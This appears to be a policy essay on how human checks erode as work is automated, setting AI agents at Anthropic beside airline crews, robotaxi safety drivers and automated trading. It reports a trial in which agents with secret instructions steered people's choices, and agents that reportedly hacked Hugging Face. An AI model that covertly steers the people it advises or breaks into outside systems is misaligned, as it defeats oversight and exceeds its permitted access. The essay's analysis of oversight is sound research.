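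A company could also leave a decision with people in name only. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it without the advice, so the size of the agents' influence is unclear. Still, an executive who approves a model's release based on an agent's summary may be approving a decision the agent has in effect made.

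Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which ones. Publishing the list now would make it easier to judge later whether the company had handed any of those decisions to agents.

### What a waiting agent costs

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum (2026). However, agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person.

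Suppose that in a ten-hour session, the agent works for two hours and spends the other eight in separate one-hour waits for human input.

| Waits removed | Length of session | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 |
| Four | 6 hours | 1.7 times |
| Seven | 3 hours | 3.3 times |
| All eight | 2 hours | 5 times |

Removing every wait makes the session five times faster, which is the most that changing human input alone can achieve. Each removal saves one hour, but the relative effect grows as the session gets shorter. Removing the first wait makes the session 11% faster, while removing the last cuts it from three hours to two, making it 50% faster. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. A reviewer who takes an hour accounts for a tenth of the session at the start and a third of it when all the other waits are gone.

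This gives companies a growing reason to remove the remaining human steps, including the most useful ones. But the 80% figure overstates the delay caused by review, because much of the waiting is presumably for a new instruction or an answer to a question. To remove those waits, Anthropic would have to let the agent decide what to do next, as well as stop checking its work.

The share of time agents spend waiting also depends on how many a person runs. Suppose an engineer has five agents, and each works for 12 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of the engineer's attention. Every agent waits 80% of the time, and the engineer handles five requests an hour. With only two agents, each would wait 50% of the time, and the engineer would still handle five requests an hour. The extra waiting matters only if the idle agents could have done something useful without the engineer. Hochstein (2026), in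 *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Research as a whole has sped up by much less than five times. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The median estimate in a March survey of 130 staff researchers was higher, at about four times what they would produce without AI. Such surveys are a weak guide, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier one for its sample size and framing, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one.

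Some Anthropic employees have built tools to keep track of the large volume of work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Employees are therefore putting more effort into supervising agents while reading a smaller share of the agents' output. Reading all of it would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

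### Evidence that rivalry is the cause

A company with no competitors would also want faster research, so the losses from waiting don't show that competition is to blame. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a company loses most by holding back when an early lead could become permanent. They quote a May 2026 essay in which Anthropic expects an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". An Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Neither statement explains why Anthropic changed any particular check.

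Rivalry has more clearly limited what outsiders can verify. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Anthropic also cited competition when it dropped a safety commitment in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its other reasons included safety requirements that one company could hardly meet by itself and the lack of government regulation.

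This argument goes further than the model of two competing firms, in which review prevented harm whatever the rival did. Anthropic claimed that a lone pause would hurt the company that paused and also fail to make the world safer.

The commitment governed whether Anthropic would build a stronger model, not which files an agent could open or which actions needed approval. Anthropic could have kept the commitment while handing all review to agents, or dropped it while keeping every human reviewer. Its decision is therefore evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary safety limit, but not that competition has caused delegation creep.

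Anthropic supports limits on the pace of development that would bind every company, which is some evidence that it isn't just blaming its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. It also expects its figures on AI-led research to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace.

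OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. A company would cross a limit only after it got better at understanding and monitoring its AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

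Anthropic took the opposite position on coding agents and argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It seems to believe that a slower pace would improve safety, but that it can't adopt one unless its competitors do too. It seems to consider approval of each command a poor safeguard, which it is happy to drop. Its support for common limits is still weak evidence of its motives, since a leading company may gain from rules that hold back those catching up, and supporting a proposal commits it to little until the others agree.

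An AI company can still pause unilaterally despite competition. OpenAI stopped some of its model training after discovering that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic's old commitment, by contrast, would have required the company to stop before anything had gone wrong.

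## Airline cockpits: from five crew to two, and the resistance to one

Companies have been handing work to AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to show where the process stops. Airlines began removing people from the cockpit soon after the Second World War, under steady pressure to cut costs. By the 1980s they were down to two pilots, and have stayed there since.

### How the crew shrank

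On a long ocean flight in the late 1940s, an airliner might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel. The last three jobs disappeared as new equipment reduced the work enough for the pilots to take it on. Voice radio replaced Morse code, so pilots could talk to controllers themselves. Inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator's charts and star sightings. By the 1980s computers could monitor the engines and alert the pilots to problems.

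Crews also grew at times. Most American airliners in 1931 had only one pilot, according to the history in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1948, after a series of accidents, American regulators required a flight engineer on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this rule with an assessment of the crew's workload, and certified the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots.

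The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted three. In 1970 arbitrators required United Air Lines to fly its 737s with a third crew member for the length of the next union contract, and three other airlines then accepted the same arrangement. But Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in 1976, and Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when their company removed it. By 1979 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. The legal minimum was always two, so the third position depended on labour contracts, which airlines could renegotiate one at a time.

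### The 1981 task force

ALPA objected again in 1980, when the FAA certified a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. President Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its chairman, McLucas, had once run the FAA, and the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force.

The union argued that a third person gave an extra margin when the workload rose, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot fell ill. It mostly didn't argue that two-pilot jets were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the others. Pilots' opinions were a poor guide, because those used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two saw no problem.

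McLucas and colleagues examined 230 accidents on scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had listed the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
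| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look safer on every line except the last. The rates imply that flights with three crew averaged about 1.8 hours and flights with two about 0.9, so rates per hour favour the larger crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so rates per departure are the better measure. Only the difference on the first line was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which probably had little to do with crew size.

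Some evidence favoured a third crew member. Two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third member saw the other aircraft first. That is about the share expected if all three were equally watchful, and it doesn't show that the pilots would have missed the aircraft without help. Three-person crews also reported more near-collisions per departure, perhaps because an extra observer notices more of them.

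McLucas and colleagues concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. They called crews of two "at least as safe" as crews of three, which is slightly more than their figures support. Seventy-four accidents are too few to rule out a small difference, and none of the accident investigators had considered whether crew size played a part. But crews of two had by then made more than 19 million departures, so a large benefit from a third person would probably have been visible.

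Over the following decades two pilots became standard on new airliners, including the largest, and the rate of fatal accidents fell a long way. Collision warnings, ground-proximity warnings, more reliable engines and better training arrived in the same period, so the fall can't be credited to removing the flight engineer. The remaining pilots may also have lost practice to automation, as Bainbridge feared. Still, the record gives little reason to think that going from three crew to two made flying less safe overall.

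ALPA once opposed two-pilot crews but now defends them. *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), published by the union, credits the safest period in American aviation partly to having at least two well-trained, rested pilots on board. ALPA's position may reflect more than a wish to protect jobs, because it conceded in 1981 that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. The second pilot also serves a purpose that the third crew member did not, which is to land the aircraft if the only other pilot collapses.

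### One pilot in cruise

Manufacturers have approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with two ideas for smaller crews. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole flight, perhaps with help from the ground. AviTrader names the Airbus A350 as a candidate for solo cruise and the Boeing 787 and 777X as possible candidates.

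The attraction of solo cruise is lower crew costs. Airlines carry a third or fourth pilot on the longest flights so that crew members can take turns to rest, and solo cruise might allow two pilots to do the job. But in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no such benefit under current rules on working hours. If a flight takes longer than two pilots may legally be on duty, letting one of them sleep doesn't solve the problem unless regulators also extend the duty limit. Airlines and manufacturers would also have to pay for new automation, procedures and training.

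Rutten and colleagues asked whether cruise flight with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as with two. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. In the version they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up fully.

Illness was one problem. In an earlier simulation study, a pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras and heart-rate sensors could not yet detect incapacitation as reliably, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one test, a pilot flying alone made an error when choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back.

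A second pilot woken from rest can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, so waking one is not an immediate remedy. The test procedure barred the returning pilot from helping for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to follow. One of the simulator experiments found no effect of grogginess on crew performance, though it had few participants. Toilet breaks are a more basic difficulty. Healthy pilots take them a little more than two hours apart on average, and a pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

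The researchers concluded that flying with one pilot during cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than finding it dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. This uncertainty counted against the proposal because its backers had to demonstrate equal safety before going ahead.

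EASA accepted the result. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to first prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights. It would consider removing a pilot only after that. Firms could test AI agents in the same way, by measuring an automated check while people still review the same actions.

Union pressure may have contributed to the decision. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) said the pause followed strong opposition from unions. But the technical objections would have been enough on their own. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) pointed out that the agency had already made clear in January, months before the final report, that cockpits would have to change.

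In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign for two people at the controls of every airliner. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes solo cruise as a proposal from manufacturers that some airlines support, and quotes the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson calling it "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is preparing specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit.

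American regulators again require a second pilot on some business jets. For 40 years, the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citations that normally need two pilots. It withdrew the exemptions in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance", according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The change affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). Pilots had kept the permission to fly alone even though the training standards that were supposed to justify it were often not met, much as an agent can keep its access after people stop checking its work. In this case, though, a regulator reviewed the permission and could withdraw it from everyone at once.

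### The two-person rule after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Several airlines responded with a rule that two people must be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant came in and could open the door if something went wrong.

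Norwegian, easyJet, Air Canada and Air Berlin adopted the rule within hours, according to Fortune's *Airlines introduce two-person cockpit rule after Alps crash* (2015). Air Berlin said many customers were worried. The head of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, at first considered the rule unnecessary, but the company gave in by that Friday, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015). Here competition spread a safety check instead of removing one, because customers knew about the danger and could easily see which airlines had acted.

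EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) recommended the rule the same day as a temporary, non-binding measure. Pilots' representatives soon called for its withdrawal. The European Cockpit Association's *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) argued that each airline should decide how to keep its cockpit secure. Unions that defend the second pilot therefore do not necessarily support every check on pilots.

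Between January and March 2016 EASA also surveyed people in the industry. Pilots sent 86% of the nearly 3,800 replies, so the agency reweighted the sample to give other groups more influence. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) reports that even after this adjustment, 165 of 268 respondents did not consider the measure effective and appropriate. They worried about security, distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The survey collected informed opinions, some of them from the pilots the rule was meant to keep under observation, but it did not measure whether the rule worked.

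In July 2016 EASA changed its advice and let each airline decide, after a risk assessment, whether to require two people in the cockpit at all times. Australia later relaxed its own two-person rule, Flight Safety Foundation reported. German airlines dropped theirs in April 2017, saying it created other risks without improving security (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). One concern was that the cockpit door opened more often, which might let an intruder in (The Local, *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash*, 2017).

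EASA reinstated the recommendation nine years later, in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites several cases in which a pilot was alone in the cockpit, including a Lufthansa flight in 2024. The agency was now mainly concerned about a lone pilot falling ill. The rule is compulsory in the United States, China and Japan, and some European airlines had kept it voluntarily. Their experience suggested that any new risks from the rule did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

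The new advice is still voluntary, but it makes two people in the cockpit the norm. Under the 2016 version, an airline assessed its risks and then decided whether to require two. Now an airline that wants to do without the second person is expected to show its national authority that its alternative is equally safe. The earlier relaxation was an open decision, not a case of delegation creep, but it rested largely on opinion. Airlines that kept the two-person rule helped supply the evidence for bringing it back.

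### Why two pilots remained

Certification before use probably did the most to keep a second pilot in the cockpit. An airliner can't enter service until its manufacturer has shown that the proposed crew can handle the workload. Manufacturers met this test for two pilots with the DC-9 in 1965 and again with the DC-9-80 in 1980, so it did not protect every job, but it stopped them from cutting the crew to one without comparable evidence.

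A common rule also removes the reward for going first, as it would in the model of two competing software companies. An airline can't win customers with cheaper single-pilot flights if no airline may offer them. In 1981, as new airlines entered the American market, McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA not to let competition lower its standards. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that British legislation requires at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so the regulator can't simply waive the requirement.

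Unions delayed the removal of the third crew position and forced a public debate, but they could not keep the position once the evidence went against them. This suggests that unions mattered less than certification. Much of the evidence came from public accident investigations, which also let every airline learn from its rivals' accidents. EASA's 2026 bulletin draws on investigations from four countries.

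Pilots have a personal reason to resist unsafe changes because they are on board. McLucas and colleagues observed that airline executives and their families fly too. The Germanwings crash was an exception, since a pilot deliberately crashed the plane.

Most of these protections are missing or weaker for AI agents. Companies can release an agent without a licence and change its limits quickly, as Anthropic did when it altered Claude Code's approval settings within months. Many failures stay private. The engineer who approves an agent's action rarely risks injury, and the customer who may lose money has no say.

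The economic pressure also differs. A second pilot works alongside the first without slowing the aircraft down, whereas an agent has to stop and wait for approval. Passengers also share the cost of the second pilot. If that pilot cost $300 an hour on a flight with 200 passengers, each would pay $1.50 an hour. But approving an agent's routine command can easily cost more than the command is worth.

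A second pilot shares the work, knows the situation and can take over, while someone approving an agent's commands may have done none of the work and be unable to finish it. The cockpit case is therefore better evidence that people will keep a capable partner than that they will keep a reviewer. Mistakes in flight are also much harder to undo than most changes to code.

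## Self-driving cars: removing the safety driver

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car during testing and takes over when the software fails. Aviation regulators approve an airliner's crew size before it carries passengers, but no equivalent rule keeps the driver in a self-driving car. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and each state decides who may test on its roads, so a company can often choose when to remove the driver. It has a strong reason to do so, because a company running self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, saves nothing on wages while it pays someone to sit in each one.

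### Uber removes two safeguards

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) how Uber had removed two safeguards before the crash.

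Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more test cars on the road. The driver now had to look away occasionally to use the tablet, and there was no second person to spot a hazard or object if the driver used a phone.

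The other safeguard was the car's own emergency braking. The Volvo came with a system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever the software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes weren't able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's emergency braking was weaker. If a hazard required very hard braking, the software waited a second to check for a false alarm and give the operator time to act. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software didn't apply it just to soften the impact.

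In Tempe, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed its response. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

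An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have avoided the crash. The Volvo's own braking system probably could have avoided it too. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the event and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for failing to plan for it. People watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, as Bainbridge had warned, and Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars. In the middle of that period, it removed the second operator from each car, who was the person most likely to notice a colleague using a phone.

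Each change made the other more dangerous. Turning off the Volvo's automatic braking made the car more dependent on its operator, and going from two operators to one made the automatic braking more important. Rasmussen described this pattern, in which people remove one defence while counting on another.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored both the second person in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking. It had also removed the one-second delay and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and, in November 2019, was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

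Uber solved the radar conflict that had justified turning off the brakes by changing the frequency of its own radars. The fix took no more than nine months once the company had a reason to make it. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

### Cruise loses its permits

By the summer of 2023 Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had gone further than Uber and was carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 10 August, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise complied but kept expanding in other cities.

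On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the car over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Even a good safety driver might not have avoided hitting her, but almost any driver would have known not to move the car while she was underneath it.

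The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented the accident by not telling officials about the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators over a poor internet connection and then failed to mention what it showed. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

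Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, recalled the software in 950 cars and lost its chief executive. It later resumed testing with safety drivers, a rollback like Uber's, but never restarted its driverless business. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi project in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

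General Motors did not mention safety, but the competition resulted partly from the suspension. In the 14 months between the suspension and the withdrawal, Waymo grew to more than 150,000 paid rides a week while Cruise had no driverless customers.

### Waymo's slower removal

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also set out to remove the driver. It started as a Google project in 2009. In 2017 it began regularly testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in a Phoenix suburb with wide streets and good weather, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. In San Francisco it started again with safety drivers, then gave driverless rides to its own employees, and only later to paying customers. In each new city, Waymo had a chance to find problems before it carried the public.

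Waymo researchers published a comparison with human drivers in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but the crash reports behind it are public and the effect is large. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and so would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

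Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. The company recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck. It issued another recall that June after a car drove into a utility pole, and a third in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars that might pass stopped school buses.

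The school bus recall shows that even a careful company may resist a tighter limit. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo updated its software. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused. A pause of a few hours a day would have protected the children while engineers looked for a better fix, but Waymo would have lost rides at busy times.

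### Tesla: from attention checks to empty seats

Tesla took a different route to the driverless car by selling driver-assistance software to the public and relying on owners to supervise it. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways, while the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Both need a driver who is ready to take over, so millions of owners are in the same position as Uber's operator, but without her three weeks of training. The NTSB had already found that inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2018.

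In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, following an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software update made warnings more prominent and could lock drivers out of Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA questioned the remedy because crashes had continued and because drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it.

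Tesla then loosened FSD's checks on driver attention. In 2024 it stopped routinely asking drivers to tug on the steering wheel if a camera could see them watching the road. This may have been an improvement, since a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. But in December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most states ban texting at the wheel. That is harder to defend as an improvement, because a driver reading a message isn't watching the road.

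The crash figures don't show that the software had become safe enough to need less checking. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed with Tesla's driver assistance in use between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. FSD subscriptions grew by only 67% in the year to September, to 1.74 million (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). The software may not have got worse, though, because subscribers may have driven more miles with it, and a growing share of those miles were in cities, where driving is harder.

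Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records linked the systems to three more fatal crashes. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it caused the crash.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Videos of cars breaking traffic rules soon prompted questions from NHTSA. On 22 January 2026 Tesla started removing the observers, whom it calls safety monitors. In July its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with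 ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla evidently did not count as notable the six driverless crashes that Motorhead found in May and June alone.

By the end of September, driverless cars had been in 24 crashes, compared with 19 for cars with monitors. The driverless cars had covered almost two million miles by then, around eight times their total three months earlier. Their mileage grew faster than the number of crashes, though Motorhead interprets the increase in crashes as a sign of worsening safety.

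| | Up to the end of June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless crashes | 6 | 18 |
| Driverless miles (approximate) | 250,000 | 1,750,000 |
| Miles per crash | 42,000 | 97,000 |

On these figures, the cars crashed less than half as often per mile in the later period, although the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The figures don't include mileage with monitors on similar streets, so they can't show whether removing the monitors made the cars less safe. They are also hard to compare with human driving, because companies must report minor bumps that most people would never mention.

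Since it began removing monitors, Tesla has still relied on remote employees in some of the hardest situations, but they see the street through a screen and usually take over after something has gone wrong. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the car, and three of these happened after the removals began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took over. By July, Tesla had reported one of these crashes as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had filed since 2021.

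Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so there is no seat from which a safety monitor could drive it. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that Tesla had certified the car itself, and that the agency wanted to know how far the certification relied on Tesla's deciding that some federal safety standards didn't apply.

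Less than two weeks later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to prove its case under oath, with up to $139 million at stake, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answer contained no information.

Meanwhile, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had been in eight crashes within about two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds during tests, with a test driver in the car.

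### Did the safer companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving industry to argue that the market can reward safety. Their 2025 essay compared Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla and found that the safer companies had done better. They believe safety was a cause of that success, and point to Cruise's loss of its permit and Uber's exit from the industry. They left open how much Tesla's approach would hurt the company.

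Cruise is their best example. The state suspended its permit after a crash, and Waymo took the lead while Cruise was off the road. But Cruise stopped service because of the suspension, not because passengers had left for a safer competitor, and the state acted partly because Cruise had not been open about what happened. A company with the same software that had been more candid might have kept its permit or got it back sooner.

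The evidence from Uber is weaker. Uber handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in that company, more than two and a half years after the crash and during a pandemic that had badly damaged its ride business. Uber had lost time and trust because of the crash, but it was also short of cash and had good reason to give up an expensive research project even without the crash.

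A good safety record may help a company survive, but four companies are also too few to separate its effect from that of funding. Alphabet could afford to let Waymo spend more than a decade on development before it had much revenue, and the same funding paid for both cautious testing and later growth. The comparison also leaves out Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen. Its owners closed it in 2022 because they no longer wanted to fund it, although no crash or lost permit had forced them to.

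Events since 2025 support part of the argument. The safer company, Waymo, still leads. It had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver by January 2025, while Tesla had driven about two million by September 2026. In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion and was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its recalls and trouble with school buses don't appear to have slowed its growth much.

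Loosening its limits has not obviously hurt Tesla, however. More than three-quarters of its new cars in North America now come with an FSD subscription, 苏 reports. Its profit fell by 43% in the third quarter of 2026, but this had more to do with research spending and lower income from regulatory credits than with safety. The $139 million at stake over the Cybercab is about 18% of that quarter's profit, which Tesla can afford, but an order to take the cars off the road would matter much more.

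Tesla's behaviour in two states is the clearest evidence that permits matter. Texas didn't require a permit to carry passengers without a driver when Tesla started its robotaxi service there, and the company removed its safety monitors seven months later. California does require one, and Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides there, while Waymo and Zoox can. The company and its technology are the same in both states, so concern for its reputation can't explain the difference.

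Visible crashes give regulators a reason to use these powers. The crashes happen on public streets, often in front of cameras, and since 2021 federal rules have required companies to report those involving automated driving. Companies that deploy AI agents have no comparable duty in most lines of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's example therefore supports their case for regulation better than their expectation that market forces will be the main safeguard.

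The Cybercab may be a better test than the four companies were. Zoox asked NHTSA for permission to use vehicles without conventional controls and received it in July 2026, while Tesla certified its own car (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, Zoox will have waited for approval that its rival did without, and the next company will have less reason to ask. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla could have up to 1,000 cars that it can't legally use.

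## Automated trading: human checks replaced by limits set in law

A company testing self-driving cars can choose to keep a person at the wheel, but stock traders can no longer have a person check each order, because computers send orders faster than anyone can read them. Regulators in the United States and Europe required trading firms to build limits into their systems rather than trying to restore human checks. The American requirement is now 15 years old.

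### How speed removed the person

In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order that could trade immediately. By October 2009, it took 0.7 seconds, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79.1% to 25.1%.

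Regulators, as well as competition, helped to remove people from trading. They once required other markets to respect a better price on the NYSE even if a person quoted it by hand. The SEC ended this protection for manual quotes in 2005, after a public consultation in which nearly everyone who commented supported the change. This gave the NYSE a strong reason to automate.

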